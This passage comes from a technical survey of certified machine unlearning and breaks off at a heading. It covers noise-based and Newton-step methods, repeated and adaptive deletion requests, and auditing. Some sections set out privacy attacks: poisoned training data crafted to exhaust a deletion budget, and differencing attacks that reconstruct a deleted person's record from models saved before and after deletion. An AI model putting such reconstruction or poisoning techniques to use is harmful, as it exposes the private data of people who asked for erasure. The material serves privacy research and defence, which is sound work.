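A larger test used a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with its last layer replaced by three new ones. The rest of the network was trained on public data and stayed fixed, so unlearning only had to change the new layers. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 85% accuracy in nine passes, 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Training with differential privacy never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, even with a much weaker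 privacy guarantee of ε = 50.

### Why hiding every starting model is too much

In one of the CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining after about one pass of fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues take the quick recovery as a sign that the network kept useful information from its original training. This is doubtful because the run also used weight decay, which halved the parameters at every step. After 30 steps, the original weights had shrunk to about a billionth of their size, far smaller than the noise. The network may instead have recovered quickly because the noise happened to be a better starting point than the usual random initialization.

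A more general argument raises the same suspicion. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, point out that the certificate covers every pair of starting models with length up to C₀, including the trained model and a random one. Suppose noisy fine-tuning from the trained model misses some target accuracy 10% of the time. At ε = 1, it then misses the target at most about 27% of the time from a random start. So if the method reliably beat retraining, it would do so almost as reliably without the trained model, and would simply be a faster way to train.

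Dolgova and Stich describe this as a tension in the theory, not a strict impossibility, because a small loss in reliability could correspond to a large difference in training time. The tension still suggests that noisy fine-tuning with a generous C₀ resembles an extreme form of passive unlearning. The noise hides the whole trained model, although it only needs to hide the effect of the deleted data.

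They also found that the method can do lasting damage to larger networks. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-Tiny, a small transformer of roughly 5.5 million parameters, noisy fine-tuning cut accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and another 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. In a large network, the noise, whose length is about σ√d, overwhelms the shortened gradient, whose length is at most C₁.

Dolgova and Stich prove that, under this method of certification, σ cannot fall below a certain level however many steps the developer takes. A different proof or algorithm might need less noise.

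### Adding noise to one block at a time

The first of Dolgova and Stich's two changes is to add the noise one block at a time. They divide the parameter space into k perpendicular blocks and run the noisy steps in one block while the others stay frozen, then move to the next. Each block gets an equal share of the privacy budget, but its parameter and gradient vectors are also shorter, so σ stays about the same. The noise vector added to a single block is shorter by a factor of about √k, but every block eventually receives noise. The benefit must therefore come from the gradient steps in later blocks, which can adapt to noise already in the earlier ones.

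The second change replaces the worst-case starting gap, 2C₀, with an estimate of the real distance between the trained and retrained models. The estimate comes from training ten pairs of networks with the same random seeds. One network in each pair is trained on the original data, and the other on data with the deleted points replaced by retained ones. The estimate is then set to a conservative value, such as a high quantile of the measured distances.

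The table gives results for ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10 with both changes.

| ε | Blocks | Lowest accuracy during unlearning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 21.8% | 88.5% |
| 30 | 4 | 20.6% | 89.3% |
| 30 | 32 | 13.5% | 88.7% |
| 50 | 4 | 41.7% | 89.9% |
| 90 | 2 | 57.6% | 90.5% |

At ε = 30, accuracy still collapses during the noisy phase, but now it recovers. The procedure takes about 90 seconds with up to 16 blocks, most of it spent on the final fine-tuning. The number of blocks has little effect on final accuracy.

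The contrast between block-wise and ordinary noisy fine-tuning is clearest on MNIST, where both methods used the estimated distance. Dolgova and Stich deleted every image of the digit 5 from the training data of a network with 4.36 million parameters. At ε = 75, test accuracy was 14.2% with ordinary noisy fine-tuning, 88.1% with the block-wise version, and 89.3% with retraining. The retrained network scores no higher because the test set still includes 5s.

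The certificates are very weak. At ε = 30, the allowed probability ratio is about ten trillion. For a ResNet-18, Dolgova and Stich used ε = 165,000, which gives no practical guarantee, so their method is in effect fast fine-tuning. After the deletion of one class, the network reached 83.4% accuracy in under a minute, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes.

Even the weak certificates depend on the estimated distance. Ten pairs of runs with randomly chosen deletions can't rule out an unusual forget set that moves the network much further. If the true distance is twice the estimate, Dolgova and Stich show how to recertify the run without repeating it, but ε can rise as much as fourfold. Preparing the estimate also takes far more computation than one retraining, so it saves computation only over many similar deletions.

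In practice this method is close to passive. In the ViT-Tiny tests, each block received only two noisy steps, during which weight decay shrank the starting gap by just 19%, and the shortened gradients could widen it. The method therefore relies almost entirely on noise to hide the deleted data's influence, and the later fine-tuning repairs the damage the noise causes.

### Rewinding the training run

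A developer who saved a copy of the network partway through training can return to that copy and finish training on the retained data. Mu and Klabjan (2024) certify this active method for non-convex losses in *Rewind-to-Delete*. The method adds Gaussian noise at the end, and the noise depends on how far back the developer goes.

Suppose training takes T full-gradient steps of size η and the developer repeats the last K of them without the deleted data. Before the saved copy, each step can add up to 2ηmL/n to the gap between the actual and reference runs, because the average gradients differ by at most 2mL/n. For a smooth loss, each step can also stretch the existing gap by a factor of 1 + ηβ. During the repeated steps both runs use the same data, so nothing new is added, but the stretching continues. The gap at the end is at most

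(2mL/(nβ)) · ((1 + ηβ)^T − (1 + ηβ)^K).

With K = 0 this is passive unlearning, and with K = T it is retraining, where the gap is zero. In between, the bound falls very slowly as K increases. For T = 1,000 and ηβ = 0.01, repeating the last 500 steps lowers the noise by less than 1%, and repeating the last 900 lowers it by 37%. The first few steps matter most in this worst case because a small early difference has the most time to grow.

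Koloskova and colleagues criticise the method for this exponential growth and for requiring a known smoothness constant. Real training runs may separate much more slowly, but a developer would need a better proof to rely on that.

### Unlearning without the original data

Noisy fine-tuning and rewinding both need the retained data, which the developer may have deleted or never had. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the missing data with a surrogate dataset, such as public images of the same kind.

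The update follows Sekhari and colleagues' Newton step, except that the Hessian of the surrogate data, H_s, stands in for that of the full training set. Subtracting the deleted points' share, H_U, gives an estimate for the retain set:

H ≈ (n·H_s − m·H_U)/(n − m).

The method is therefore active, but its noise must also cover the error in the Hessian. Basaran and colleagues bound this error using the total variation (TV) distance between the original and surrogate distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions.

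If the two datasets are the same size and m is small, the extra residual is at most about 2mβL·TV/(nλ²). This bound is proportional to m/n, as the passive distance is, whereas the ordinary Newton residual is proportional to (m/n)². Dividing the bound by the passive distance mL/(nλ) gives 2β·TV/λ, so the certified noise can be lower than passive noise only if TV is below λ/(2β). With β/λ = 25, TV must be below 2%.

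The developer doesn't know TV either. Basaran and colleagues estimate it by training a second model on the surrogate data and comparing its predictions with the original model's. They also generate artificial inputs from the original model to compare the two input distributions. They acknowledge that an estimate gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem. Like Zhang and colleagues, they also tune the loss constants, which they acknowledge may make the certificate only approximate.

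In their main tests, they deleted 10% of the data from linear classifiers on top of ResNet-18 features. The table shows test accuracy for the surrogate data that differed most from the original.

| Dataset | Retraining | Newton step with original data | Newton step with surrogate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.2% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| Stanford Dogs | 73.7% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Caltech-256 | 72.0% | 70.8% | 71.5% |

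These models lose little accuracy, but the theory assumes a strongly convex loss. Basaran and colleagues also ran the method on networks with one or two convolutional layers, where that assumption fails and the theorem does not apply. For convex models, it is simpler for a developer who plans ahead to store the original Hessian before discarding the data.

### The largest networks with a meaningful certificate

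As of late 2026, the largest model with a meaningful unlearning certificate seems to be VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters and a passive certificate of ε = 2 for each training sequence.

Certificates for networks that change after a deletion request cover far smaller models or promise much less:

| Network | Parameters that unlearning changes | ε | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koloskova and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network | 20,000 | 1 | None on the loss |
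| Koloskova and colleagues' ResNet-18 | Three new layers only | 1 | Public data trained the rest |
| Dolgova and Stich's ViT-Tiny | About 5.5 million | 30 to 90 | The estimated distance is large enough |

VaultGemma therefore has 50,000 times as many parameters as the network for which noisy fine-tuning certified every weight at ε = 1. Koloskova and colleagues expect large models to be difficult because the total length of the noise grows with √d. The noise used to train VaultGemma grows in the same way, but its developers had to deal with it only once, during a training run with enormous batches, whereas a developer who adds noise after a deletion request has to repair the model each time.

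## Repeated deletion requests

The certificates described so far cover a single request, which may include many data points. But requests arrive one after another, and a developer can't save them up for long, because the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay". If the developer applies a one-request method repeatedly, the small errors left by each update add up. The noise also accumulates, so 100 equal additions move the parameters about ten times as far as one. Each use of the certificate also increases ε.

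### Chaining certificates

Huang and Canonne work out how fast the guarantee weakens. If a method is (ε, δ)-unlearning for up to m points, then using it on k requests in sequence gives a guarantee of

(kε, δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)).

The result holds under four conditions. The unlearner must be lazy, meaning that an empty request leaves the model unchanged. It must use no side information, no point may appear in two requests, and all the requests together may contain at most m points.

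The proof handles one request at a time. After the first, the model is (ε, δ)-close to one trained without the first forget set. The second call is a function of that model, so by the post-processing rule it can't widen the gap. On the freshly trained model, the second call is an ordinary first request, which adds another ε. The proof needs laziness because the reference run ends with an empty request, which must return the trained model itself. Side information would break the proof, because the certificate guarantees only that the models are close, and the stored information could still differ.

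ε grows with the number of requests in the same way as in the one-at-a-time argument for group privacy. Ten requests at ε = 0.5 each give a total of ε = 5, whereas a single request to delete all the same points would give only ε = 0.5.

For a model trained with differential privacy (DP), the chaining bound is looser than necessary. The unlearner returns the same model every time, so the original certificate for m points holds until the total number of deleted points exceeds m. The Newton method with noise added afterwards doesn't meet the conditions, because it uses a stored Hessian and adds noise even when the deletion request is empty. Huang and Canonne nevertheless describe Sekhari and colleagues' algorithms as lazy.

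### A running budget for the residual

Guo and colleagues keep ε fixed and let the amount of computation vary instead. The random tilt b in their training loss can hide gradient residuals only up to a fixed budget. The developer therefore adds up the bounds on the residuals from successive Newton steps and retrains with a fresh b when the total exceeds the budget.

The bounds can be added because each updated model exactly minimizes a training loss with a slightly different linear term. The next Newton step therefore starts from an exact minimum, as it would after full training, and adds a residual no larger than the bound for a single deletion. After T deletions, the total residual is at most T times that bound.

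On the LSUN photos, 10,000 Newton steps fit within the budget and would take about 80 minutes, compared with about two weeks for retraining after every request.

The residuals accumulate because each step uses only the gradients of the points being deleted, so it removes their influence without correcting errors from earlier requests. Gradient steps on the retained data shrink both old and new errors because they pull the model toward the current minimum.

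### A hidden model or a published one

Suppose each deletion moves the minimum by at most s, and the developer takes I gradient steps per request, which shrink the distance to the minimum by a factor of γ^I. If r is the residual before a request, then the residual afterwards is at most γ^I·(r + s). With s = 1 and γ^I = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one request, 0.11 after two and 0.111 after three. It never exceeds

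s·γ^I/(1 − γ^I),

which is 0.1111 here. This limit is where the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ^I) in Neel and colleagues' noise formula comes from, and it lets them fix one noise level for an unlimited sequence of requests. They call unlearning "strong" if the error doesn't depend on the number of earlier requests and the work per request grows at most logarithmically with it. Guo and colleagues' method is "weak" by this standard.

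The calculation assumes that each update starts from the secret noiseless model, which might let a thief detect a deleted point.

The safer option is to discard the noiseless model and start each update from the last published one. The steps then also have to undo the noise. Neel and colleagues prove that this takes an extra

ln(ln(4di/δ)) / ln(1/γ)

steps for the i-th request. With 100 parameters, a condition number of 3.5, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, a request that takes 12 steps from the hidden model takes 17 from the published one, and the millionth request takes 18. Their formula also requires about twice as much noise, and the proof needs at least 16 steps per request in this example. That is a modest price for not having to guard a secret model.

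The option isn't available for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. Even with an added penalty, Neel and colleagues need the hidden model for their proofs. They also offer a weak version for these losses with a smaller error, but the number of steps for each request grows with the square of its place in the sequence, so the tenth request takes 100 times as many steps as the first.

### Passive unlearning on a stream of data

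Some models are trained indefinitely with online gradient descent, which takes one gradient step on each data point as it arrives. Hu and colleagues adapt both passive and active unlearning to this setting. After a deletion, every later output must be hard to distinguish from the output of a run that skipped the deleted point.

Their passive algorithm learns as usual and adds Gaussian noise only when someone requests a deletion. Consider two runs, one that sees a point at time u and one that skips it. They are identical until time u, when the first takes a step of length at most Δ and the second stays put. From then on both take steps on the same points, and each step shrinks the gap by a factor of γ. If the request arrives at time τ, the noise has to hide a distance of at most

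γ^(τ−u)·Δ.

With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, the first deletion at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 needs the following noise:

| Steps since the model saw the point | Remaining influence | Noise per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.00003 |

Deleting an old point requires almost no noise, but only because the point's influence on the model has faded. The influence of all other old data has faded too, so the model learns poorly from a long stream. Settling on a good answer requires smaller and smaller training steps, but with smaller steps, the gap between the models trained with and without the deleted point also shrinks more slowly.

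Hu and colleagues' theorem for strongly convex losses uses steps of size 1/(λt) at time t but keeps γ fixed at (β − λ)/(β + λ). This can't be right in general. For the loss ½(w − z)², these steps compute the running mean of the numbers seen so far. Both β and λ are 1, so γ = 0, and the formula gives zero noise one step after a number arrives. But a number between 0 and 1 can shift the mean of τ numbers by up to 1/τ, however long ago it arrived, so old and new points need the same noise in this example.

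If the loss is only convex, γ = 1 and a point's influence doesn't fade as training continues. The steps shrink in proportion to 1/√t, so early points moved the model further and deleting them requires more noise. Deleting the 100th point requires ten times as much noise as deleting the 10,000th.

### Regret and the active alternative

Researchers judge online algorithms by regret, the algorithm's total loss over T time steps minus that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. Regret of √T over a million steps is 1,000, or 0.001 per step. Hu and colleagues let this comparison model change after each deletion request, so that it never uses a deleted point.

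The table gives their bounds for k deletions and d parameters, omitting constants and the dependence on ε. The values use T = 1,000,000, k = 10 and d = 20. The bound for convex losses also assumes that the total loss rises at least quadratically away from its minimum, and that people don't delete very early points.

| Method | Strongly convex loss | Convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining after each deletion | log T ≈ 14 | √T = 1,000 |
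| Passive | log T + k²d ≈ 2,014 | √T + k²d = 3,000 |
| Active | log T + k²d ≈ 2,014 | No bound |
| Discarding the model and starting again | k log T ≈ 138 | k√T = 10,000 |

The bound for the passive method with a strongly convex loss probably still holds despite the problem with γ, because an influence of order 1/τ is already small late in the stream. The deletion term in the bound doesn't grow with T, so it becomes negligible per step on a long enough stream.

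Hu and colleagues conclude that their methods beat starting again by a factor of k. In this example, the passive method's bound is lower for convex losses. For strongly convex losses, it would be lower only if log T exceeded about 200, which no real stream will reach. The k²d term is a loose upper bound, so the passive method may do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The active algorithm combines online learning with Descent-to-Delete. When a request arrives, the developer takes gradient steps on all the points seen so far, then on all of them except the one to be deleted, and finally adds noise. The first phase is necessary because the noise calculation starts from the minimum that an offline method would have found, and an online model can be far from it.

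If the condition number is 3.5 and λ times the diameter of the parameter space equals L, the two phases take about 24 and 9 steps after a million points and ten deletions. Hu and colleagues list this as far less computation than retraining, but each step reads all million points, while replaying the stream without the deleted point reads each remaining point only once.

The theorem also assumes that each request is to delete a point that arrived since the previous request. The regret bound requires that almost the same model fit each point between two requests best. For a running mean, the numbers would have to be nearly equal. The passive algorithm needs neither assumption and doesn't have to store the stream, so it seems more practical.

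### Requests that depend on earlier models

People may ask for deletion because of what a released model reveals about them. If researchers publish an attack that identifies some of the people in a training set, those people become more likely to withdraw their data. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) call such requests adaptive in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, and point out that many proofs assume requests are independent of the random choices made in training.

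The main example is SISA, which splits the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each. To delete a point, the developer retrains only the model for its shard. This is exact unlearning as long as nobody chooses which points to delete by looking at the models.

Suppose every record appears twice, there are three shards, and each model is a lookup table of the records in its own shard. The majority vote is right when the two copies are in different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the records. If people delete exactly the records that the vote gets right, both copies of every remaining record are in the same shard, and the vote gets all of them wrong. Retraining would split the remaining data afresh and bring accuracy back to about two thirds, so the models after deletion are very different from retrained ones.

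Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA with neural networks on three image datasets, using two or six shards. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose network was most confident in its correct label, then deleted the images they had guessed were in the first half of the shards. If the whole system were retrained from scratch, either half would be equally likely to have the less accurate networks. With SISA, the targeted half was less accurate often enough to distinguish SISA from full retraining. Adding modest noise during training defeated the attack and lowered accuracy slightly, but their theorems require far more noise.

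Methods that train deterministically and draw fresh noise after each request keep their guarantees, because earlier releases reveal nothing about the new noise. These include Sekhari and colleagues' Newton step and the basic form of Descent-to-Delete. The variant of Descent-to-Delete that splits a random resample into parts lacks this protection.

It is doubtful that Guo and colleagues' method is safe, though Gupta and colleagues include it among the safe methods. The method draws the tilt b before training, and anyone who knows the training data can work out b from the released model. If people choose their deletion requests based on b, the unlearned model still contains that b, whereas retraining would draw a new one.

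A model trained with DP has the same formal weakness, since its noise was also added before the requests. The deleted person's privacy is still protected, because the DP guarantee covers everything people do after seeing the model, including deciding what to delete.

For other methods, Gupta and colleagues prove that a guarantee for non-adaptive requests carries over to adaptive ones if everything published is differentially private with respect to the algorithm's internal randomness. In their version of SISA, the developer keeps the models secret and adds noise to the combined predictions. Each prediction uses up part of a privacy budget, and the developer retrains everything when the budget runs out. If each prediction has ε = 0.001 and the total may reach 0.5 with δ = 0.00001, the budget lasts for about 2,700 predictions. Gupta and colleagues concede that the constants are too weak for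 most realistic uses.

*Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that even perfect retraining can fail to remove a deleted record's influence, because adaptive requests can leave a trace of that record in the remaining data. Suppose a released model reveals that one patient has a disease, and 100 other people withdraw their data only because of this. After the patient's own record is deleted, the diagnosis can still be inferred from the absence of the other 100, and a model retrained on the remaining data can reveal it.

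*Forget Unlearning* proposes protecting the existing records too, so that no released model can steer later requests toward one person's data, and keeping no hidden state that could leak after a deletion. Passive noise added at training time suits these requirements well. An active method generally doesn't, because it adds only enough noise to hide the residual left after subtraction, and an exact model may have been released before the first request.

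### Poisoned data that forces retraining

Attackers can also target the residual budget. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked Guo and colleagues' method by contributing training data designed to require a lot of computation to delete and then requesting its deletion.

The attacker controls a few accounts and starts from ordinary examples. The attacker then uses gradient steps to adjust the examples' features, but not their labels, so that the Newton step for removing them is as large as possible. For images, the changes in brightness could add up to at most 5% of the full range across all pixels, so that a person checking the data would be unlikely to notice. Fewer than 1% of the training points were poisoned.

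Marchant and colleagues trained logistic regression with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 and repeated each test 100 times. They counted how many requests the developer could process before the budget ran out.

| Dataset | Ordinary requests before retraining | Poisoned requests before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| MNIST, 3s against 8s | 132 | 8.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, images of clothing | 119 | 38.9 |
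| Phone sensor data, six activities | 42.2 | 9.0 |

The poison changed the initial model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the developer would not have noticed it from test scores. The attacker doesn't need to see other people's data, because poison crafted from similar public images worked about as well. On the 3s and 8s, the model needed retraining after 7.9 requests with this poison.

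Over 500 requests on the 3s and 8s, the share that triggered retraining rose from 0.66% to 7.7%. Based on Guo and colleagues' timings for the same task, the total time would rise from about 70 seconds to ten minutes. Retraining every time would take just over two hours, so unlearning would still be about 13 times as fast. With a tenth of the noise, poisoned requests triggered retraining 54% of the time, and unlearning would be less than twice as fast as retraining every time.

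A developer can resist the attack by adding more noise or increasing the penalty, but both reduce accuracy. On the 3s and 8s, making the penalty ten times larger let the model process 512 poisoned requests before retraining, but lowered its accuracy before the attack from 95.4% to 92.6%. Filtering out influential points would also remove legitimate but unusual ones.

Marchant and colleagues expect that similar attacks would work on Sekhari and colleagues' and Neel and colleagues' methods. But as published, both methods set the noise and the number of steps from worst-case constants, so a crafted point takes no more work to delete than any other, as long as it stays within the assumed limit on gradients. Guo and colleagues' method is vulnerable because it measures the residual on the actual data, which is also why its budget lasts so much longer in ordinary use. Benarroch and colleagues' per-instance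 noise has a related weakness, since a point crafted to have a large influence would get more noise and leave a less accurate model.

Passive methods with worst-case noise are not vulnerable to this attack, because they have no residual to inflate. But an attacker with enough fake accounts could use up the limit of m deletions with ordinary data, and the developer would then have to retrain.

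## What attackers and auditors can learn after a deletion

The (ε, δ) certificate limits what anyone can learn from the model released after a deletion, but not what they can learn by comparing that model with the earlier one. Even perfect retraining, which has ε = δ = 0, doesn't prevent this. For example, anyone who knows the mean of 10,000 numbers before and after one is deleted can recover the deleted number by multiplying each mean by its count and subtracting. The same kind of comparison, called a differencing attack, works on trained models, and the attacker only needs to have saved the old model or some of its answers.

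### Recovering a record from two linear models

In ridge regression, the trained parameters w_S satisfy C·w_S = Σ yᵢxᵢ. The sum runs over the training records, each with data vector xᵢ and label yᵢ, and C is XᵀX plus the penalty. Deleting a record (x, y) removes xxᵀ from C and yx from the sum. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

C·(w_S − w_R) = (y − xᵀw_R)·x.

The bracket is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted record. Multiplying the change in parameters by C therefore gives the deleted data vector, up to a scale factor. Linear models usually include a constant feature equal to 1, so the attacker can remove the scale factor by dividing the result by its entry for that feature.

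Suppose five people have x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The first four have y = x, and the fifth has y = 7. With no penalty, the fitted line has slope 2 and intercept 1. After the fifth person is deleted, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. Here C multiplies the slope by 10 and the intercept by 5, so the change of (1, 1) becomes (10, 5). Dividing 10 by 5 gives the deleted person's x = 2. The second number, 5, is the new line's error for that person. The line predicts 2 there, so y = 7.

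Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, built an attack on this identity, estimating C from public data of the same kind. For other losses they use

(n − 1)·H·(w_R − w_S) ≈ ∇f(w_S, z),

where z is the deleted record and H is the Hessian, again estimated from public data. This is the Newton update of active unlearning run backward. In logistic regression, the gradient of the data loss is the data vector times the prediction error, so the same division recovers the record.

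They split each dataset into a private part for training and a public part for the attacker. They then deleted one private record at a time, fully retrained the model and tried to reconstruct the record from the parameters before and after the deletion. The attacker knew neither the record's features nor its label. The reconstructions were nearly perfect for ridge regressions that predict income from US survey data. They were less exact for logistic regression and support vector machines, but many were still very similar to the deleted records.

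The attack also produced recognisable copies of deleted images from CIFAR-10 classifiers that were only 40% to 50% accurate, so even inaccurate models can leak deleted data. On the income data, a strong membership test applied to a single model did little better than guessing, so almost all of the risk came from the deletion.

### Attacks that need only the model's answers

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to show that unlearning can expose the deleted record. The attacker gets the model's predicted probabilities on a record from before and after the deletion, without seeing the parameters, and guesses whether the developer deleted that record or never had it. To learn what a deletion looks like, the attacker trains similar models on other data, deletes records from them and fits a classifier to the resulting changes in probabilities.

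The table shows the probability that the attack ranks a deleted record above one the model never used. Random guessing would score 0.5. The developer retrained from scratch in every case.

| Data and model | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income data, decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |
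| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

Deleting several records at once helps hide each of them. On Insta-NY, the attack's score for logistic regression fell from 0.972 for one deletion to 0.842 for ten out of 5,000. Publishing only the predicted label brought the attack close to guessing, but publishing just the highest probability hardly weakened it.

Later work introduced more kinds of attack. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) formally defines the problem and shows that an attacker who can reconstruct a deleted record can also tell which record it was. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) extends attacks on deep networks from inferring whether a record was in the training data to revealing the content of the deleted data.

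### How much the smaller noise gives away

Passive methods don't help this attacker. Heinzler and colleagues point out that training with differential privacy (DP) leaves no second model to subtract, and that noise added on request reveals nothing more about the deleted records as long as its level doesn't depend on the data.

An active update is different because it moves the model by roughly the influence of the forget set. Let D be the largest distance the deletions could move the model, and let c be the usual noise multiplier, about 9.7 at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. Passive noise is cD. If an active update allows k times less noise, then the shift can be as large as

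D/σ = k/c standard deviations.

The less noise the active method needs to meet the certificate, the more it can reveal to someone who kept the old model. In the earlier example with 10,000 points and λ = 0.1, a Newton step cut the noise twentyfold. Ten deletions could then shift the model by 2.1 standard deviations of the noise, and an attacker who knows which direction to check could detect up to 66% of such shifts with a false-alarm rate of 5%. With 100,000 points and M = ¼, the step cut the noise 800-fold. Ten deletions could then shift the model by 82 standard deviations, and a single deletion could shift it by eight, which the attacker would almost certainly detect.

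Reconstructing an unknown record is harder than checking a suspected one, because the noise affects every coordinate. In the second example with 50 parameters, the noise in the recovered gradient would typically have a length of at least 0.86, while the gradient has a length of at most 1. The attacker could confirm a guess but could reconstruct an unknown record only roughly.

Guo and colleagues' method lacks even this protection. Its noise is already in both models, so the difference between them is exactly the Newton step.

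### The price of protecting both models

An attacker who has the models from before and after a deletion can ignore the second one. Any guarantee that hides the deleted record from this attacker must therefore hide it in the first model alone, so that model must be differentially private for that record. Later updates then can't weaken the guarantee for the deleted person if they use only the first model and the retained data. Gradient steps from the first model meet this condition, but a Newton step computed from the deleted records' gradients doesn't, so it needs its own privacy budget.

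In the example with 10,000 points and 50 parameters, differential privacy (DP) for a single record requires noise of 0.0097 per parameter and raises the expected loss by at most 0.0024. The Newton method needs noise of 0.0048 for ten deletions, which raises the expected loss by at most 0.0006. If one person contributed ten records, the DP noise rises to 0.097 and the bound on the loss increase to 0.23.

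Chen and colleagues tested this defence by training both the original and the retrained logistic regression models with DP-SGD. At ε = 4.64, the attack's score on Insta-NY fell from about 0.97 to between 0.51 and 0.52. They warn that the noise also lowers the models' accuracy.

### Harm to people whose records stay

A deletion can also expose people who never asked for one. Chen and colleagues found that this effect was small, with scores below 0.6 for retained records. More recent attacks target these records directly. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) shows that comparing the two models helps an attacker identify retained records. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning algorithms on six datasets and reports added risk to retained data. Among the defences tested there, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, best balanced privacy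 and accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an exact median. Suppose a dataset has ten 0s, one person's private value w between 0 and 1, and twelve 1s. The median is 1. If someone with a 1 deletes their record, the two middle values become w and 1. A developer who publishes the lower one as the median reveals w, so the person who requested the deletion learns another person's private value.

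Their main theorem uses a task that an algorithm can perform once under DP, to avoid the objection that an exact median is never private. The data contain ordinary records and some number of identical markers. A fixed list contains n counting questions, each about how many ordinary records fall in some set. The algorithm must answer one short batch of these questions, and the number of markers determines which batch.

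An attacker who owns the markers deletes a few at a time. Each round of deletions gives the attacker approximate answers to a new batch of queries, until the whole list is covered. The attacker can then use a 2008 result by Dwork and Yekhanin to recover almost every ordinary record, unless the errors in the answers are of order √n. The number of markers must grow with n, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

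This holds for any algorithm that keeps answering accurately, so a better unlearning method can't prevent it. A differentially private answer that never changes would be safe, but it would soon no longer match the questions being asked. The task is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary classifier leaks this badly. Cohen and colleagues also simulated a more natural case, k-means clustering of points on a line. The attacker's deletions shifted the cluster centres, which several times exposed another person's exact value.

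### A definition that protects the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues propose a different requirement. Let A₀ be the first output, u₁ to u_k the deleted records, and Aᵢ the output after the i-th deletion. An algorithm is k-undeleted-safe if there is a simulator such that

Sim(A₀, u₁, …, u_k) ≈ (A₀, A₁, …, A_k)

for every dataset and every sequence of up to k deletions. The simulator never sees the retained records. If it can still produce a convincing copy of the whole sequence, the later outputs reveal nothing about those records beyond what the first output and the deleted records already gave away. Stronger versions let the attacker choose deletions in response to earlier outputs.

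Passive unlearning meets this definition if the model never changes, because the simulator can output the same model. It also meets the definition if the developer adds noise of a fixed size on request, because the simulator can add noise of the same size. If the size of the noise depends on the retain set, passive unlearning doesn't meet the definition in general, because the simulator can't access those records.

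Most active methods have the same difficulty, because gradient steps use the retained records directly and a Newton step uses their Hessian. Cohen and colleagues allow a version of their definition that permits a specified extra leak, and a single Newton step would satisfy it if the simulator also received the stored Hessian. A developer could then limit the harm by making the Hessian differentially private, though this would make the step less accurate.

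Cohen and colleagues' method is to find a set of totals that determines the result, publish them once with DP noise, and subtract each deleted record's exact contribution. For a sum of numbers, the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions, but the difference between two successive outputs is exactly the deleted number. They accept this because people can weigh that risk before they request deletion, while those who stay have no say. According to their survey, stricter definitions forbid even an exact sum or a public noticeboard from which people can remove their posts.

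### Testing an unlearning method

The certificate gives auditors something to test. Let P₁ and P₂ be the outputs after deleting two different forget sets from datasets with the same retain set. Both must be close to the same reference output Q, so for any event W,

Pr[P₁ ∈ W] ≤ e^ε·Pr[Q ∈ W] + δ ≤ e^(2ε)·Pr[P₂ ∈ W] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

The auditor can therefore compare P₁ with P₂ without running the reference. If a coin flip decides which forget set the developer uses, nobody should be able to guess the set correctly more than about 73% of the time at ε = 0.5.

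Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turned this into a test with many guesses per run. They divide a pool of candidate records into batches. In each run, they add a random half of the batches to the training data, train the model, and then unlearn those batches. The auditor sees only the unlearned model's outputs and guesses which batches were added. Enough correct guesses rule out small values of ε with 95% confidence.

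The CIFAR-100 experiment used a small network with about 55% accuracy and a pool of 4,500 images. The table lists the lower bounds on ε.

| Method | Random images | Images from mostly separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| Newton-type step with noise of 0.001 | 142.5 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 81.5 | 84 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |
| Alternating between the two | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 |
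| Certified noisy fine-tuning | about 0 | about 0 |

Ordinary scores would not have shown much of this. After fine-tuning, the network classified 59% of the random forget images correctly, close to its 53% on test images, yet the audit's lower bound on ε was 81.5. On a character-level model of Shakespeare's plays, the lower bounds for uncertified methods were smaller, between 0.17 and about 16.

The Newton-type method comes from Zhang and colleagues' paper on certified unlearning for deep networks. Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute its failure to the network's non-convex loss. However, they chose the noise level instead of deriving it from a proven residual, so their result shows that the method failed as they ran it but doesn't contradict its theorem. Raising the noise to 0.01 lowered the bound to 0.2 but cut test accuracy from 51% to 19%.

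### How to read a low bound

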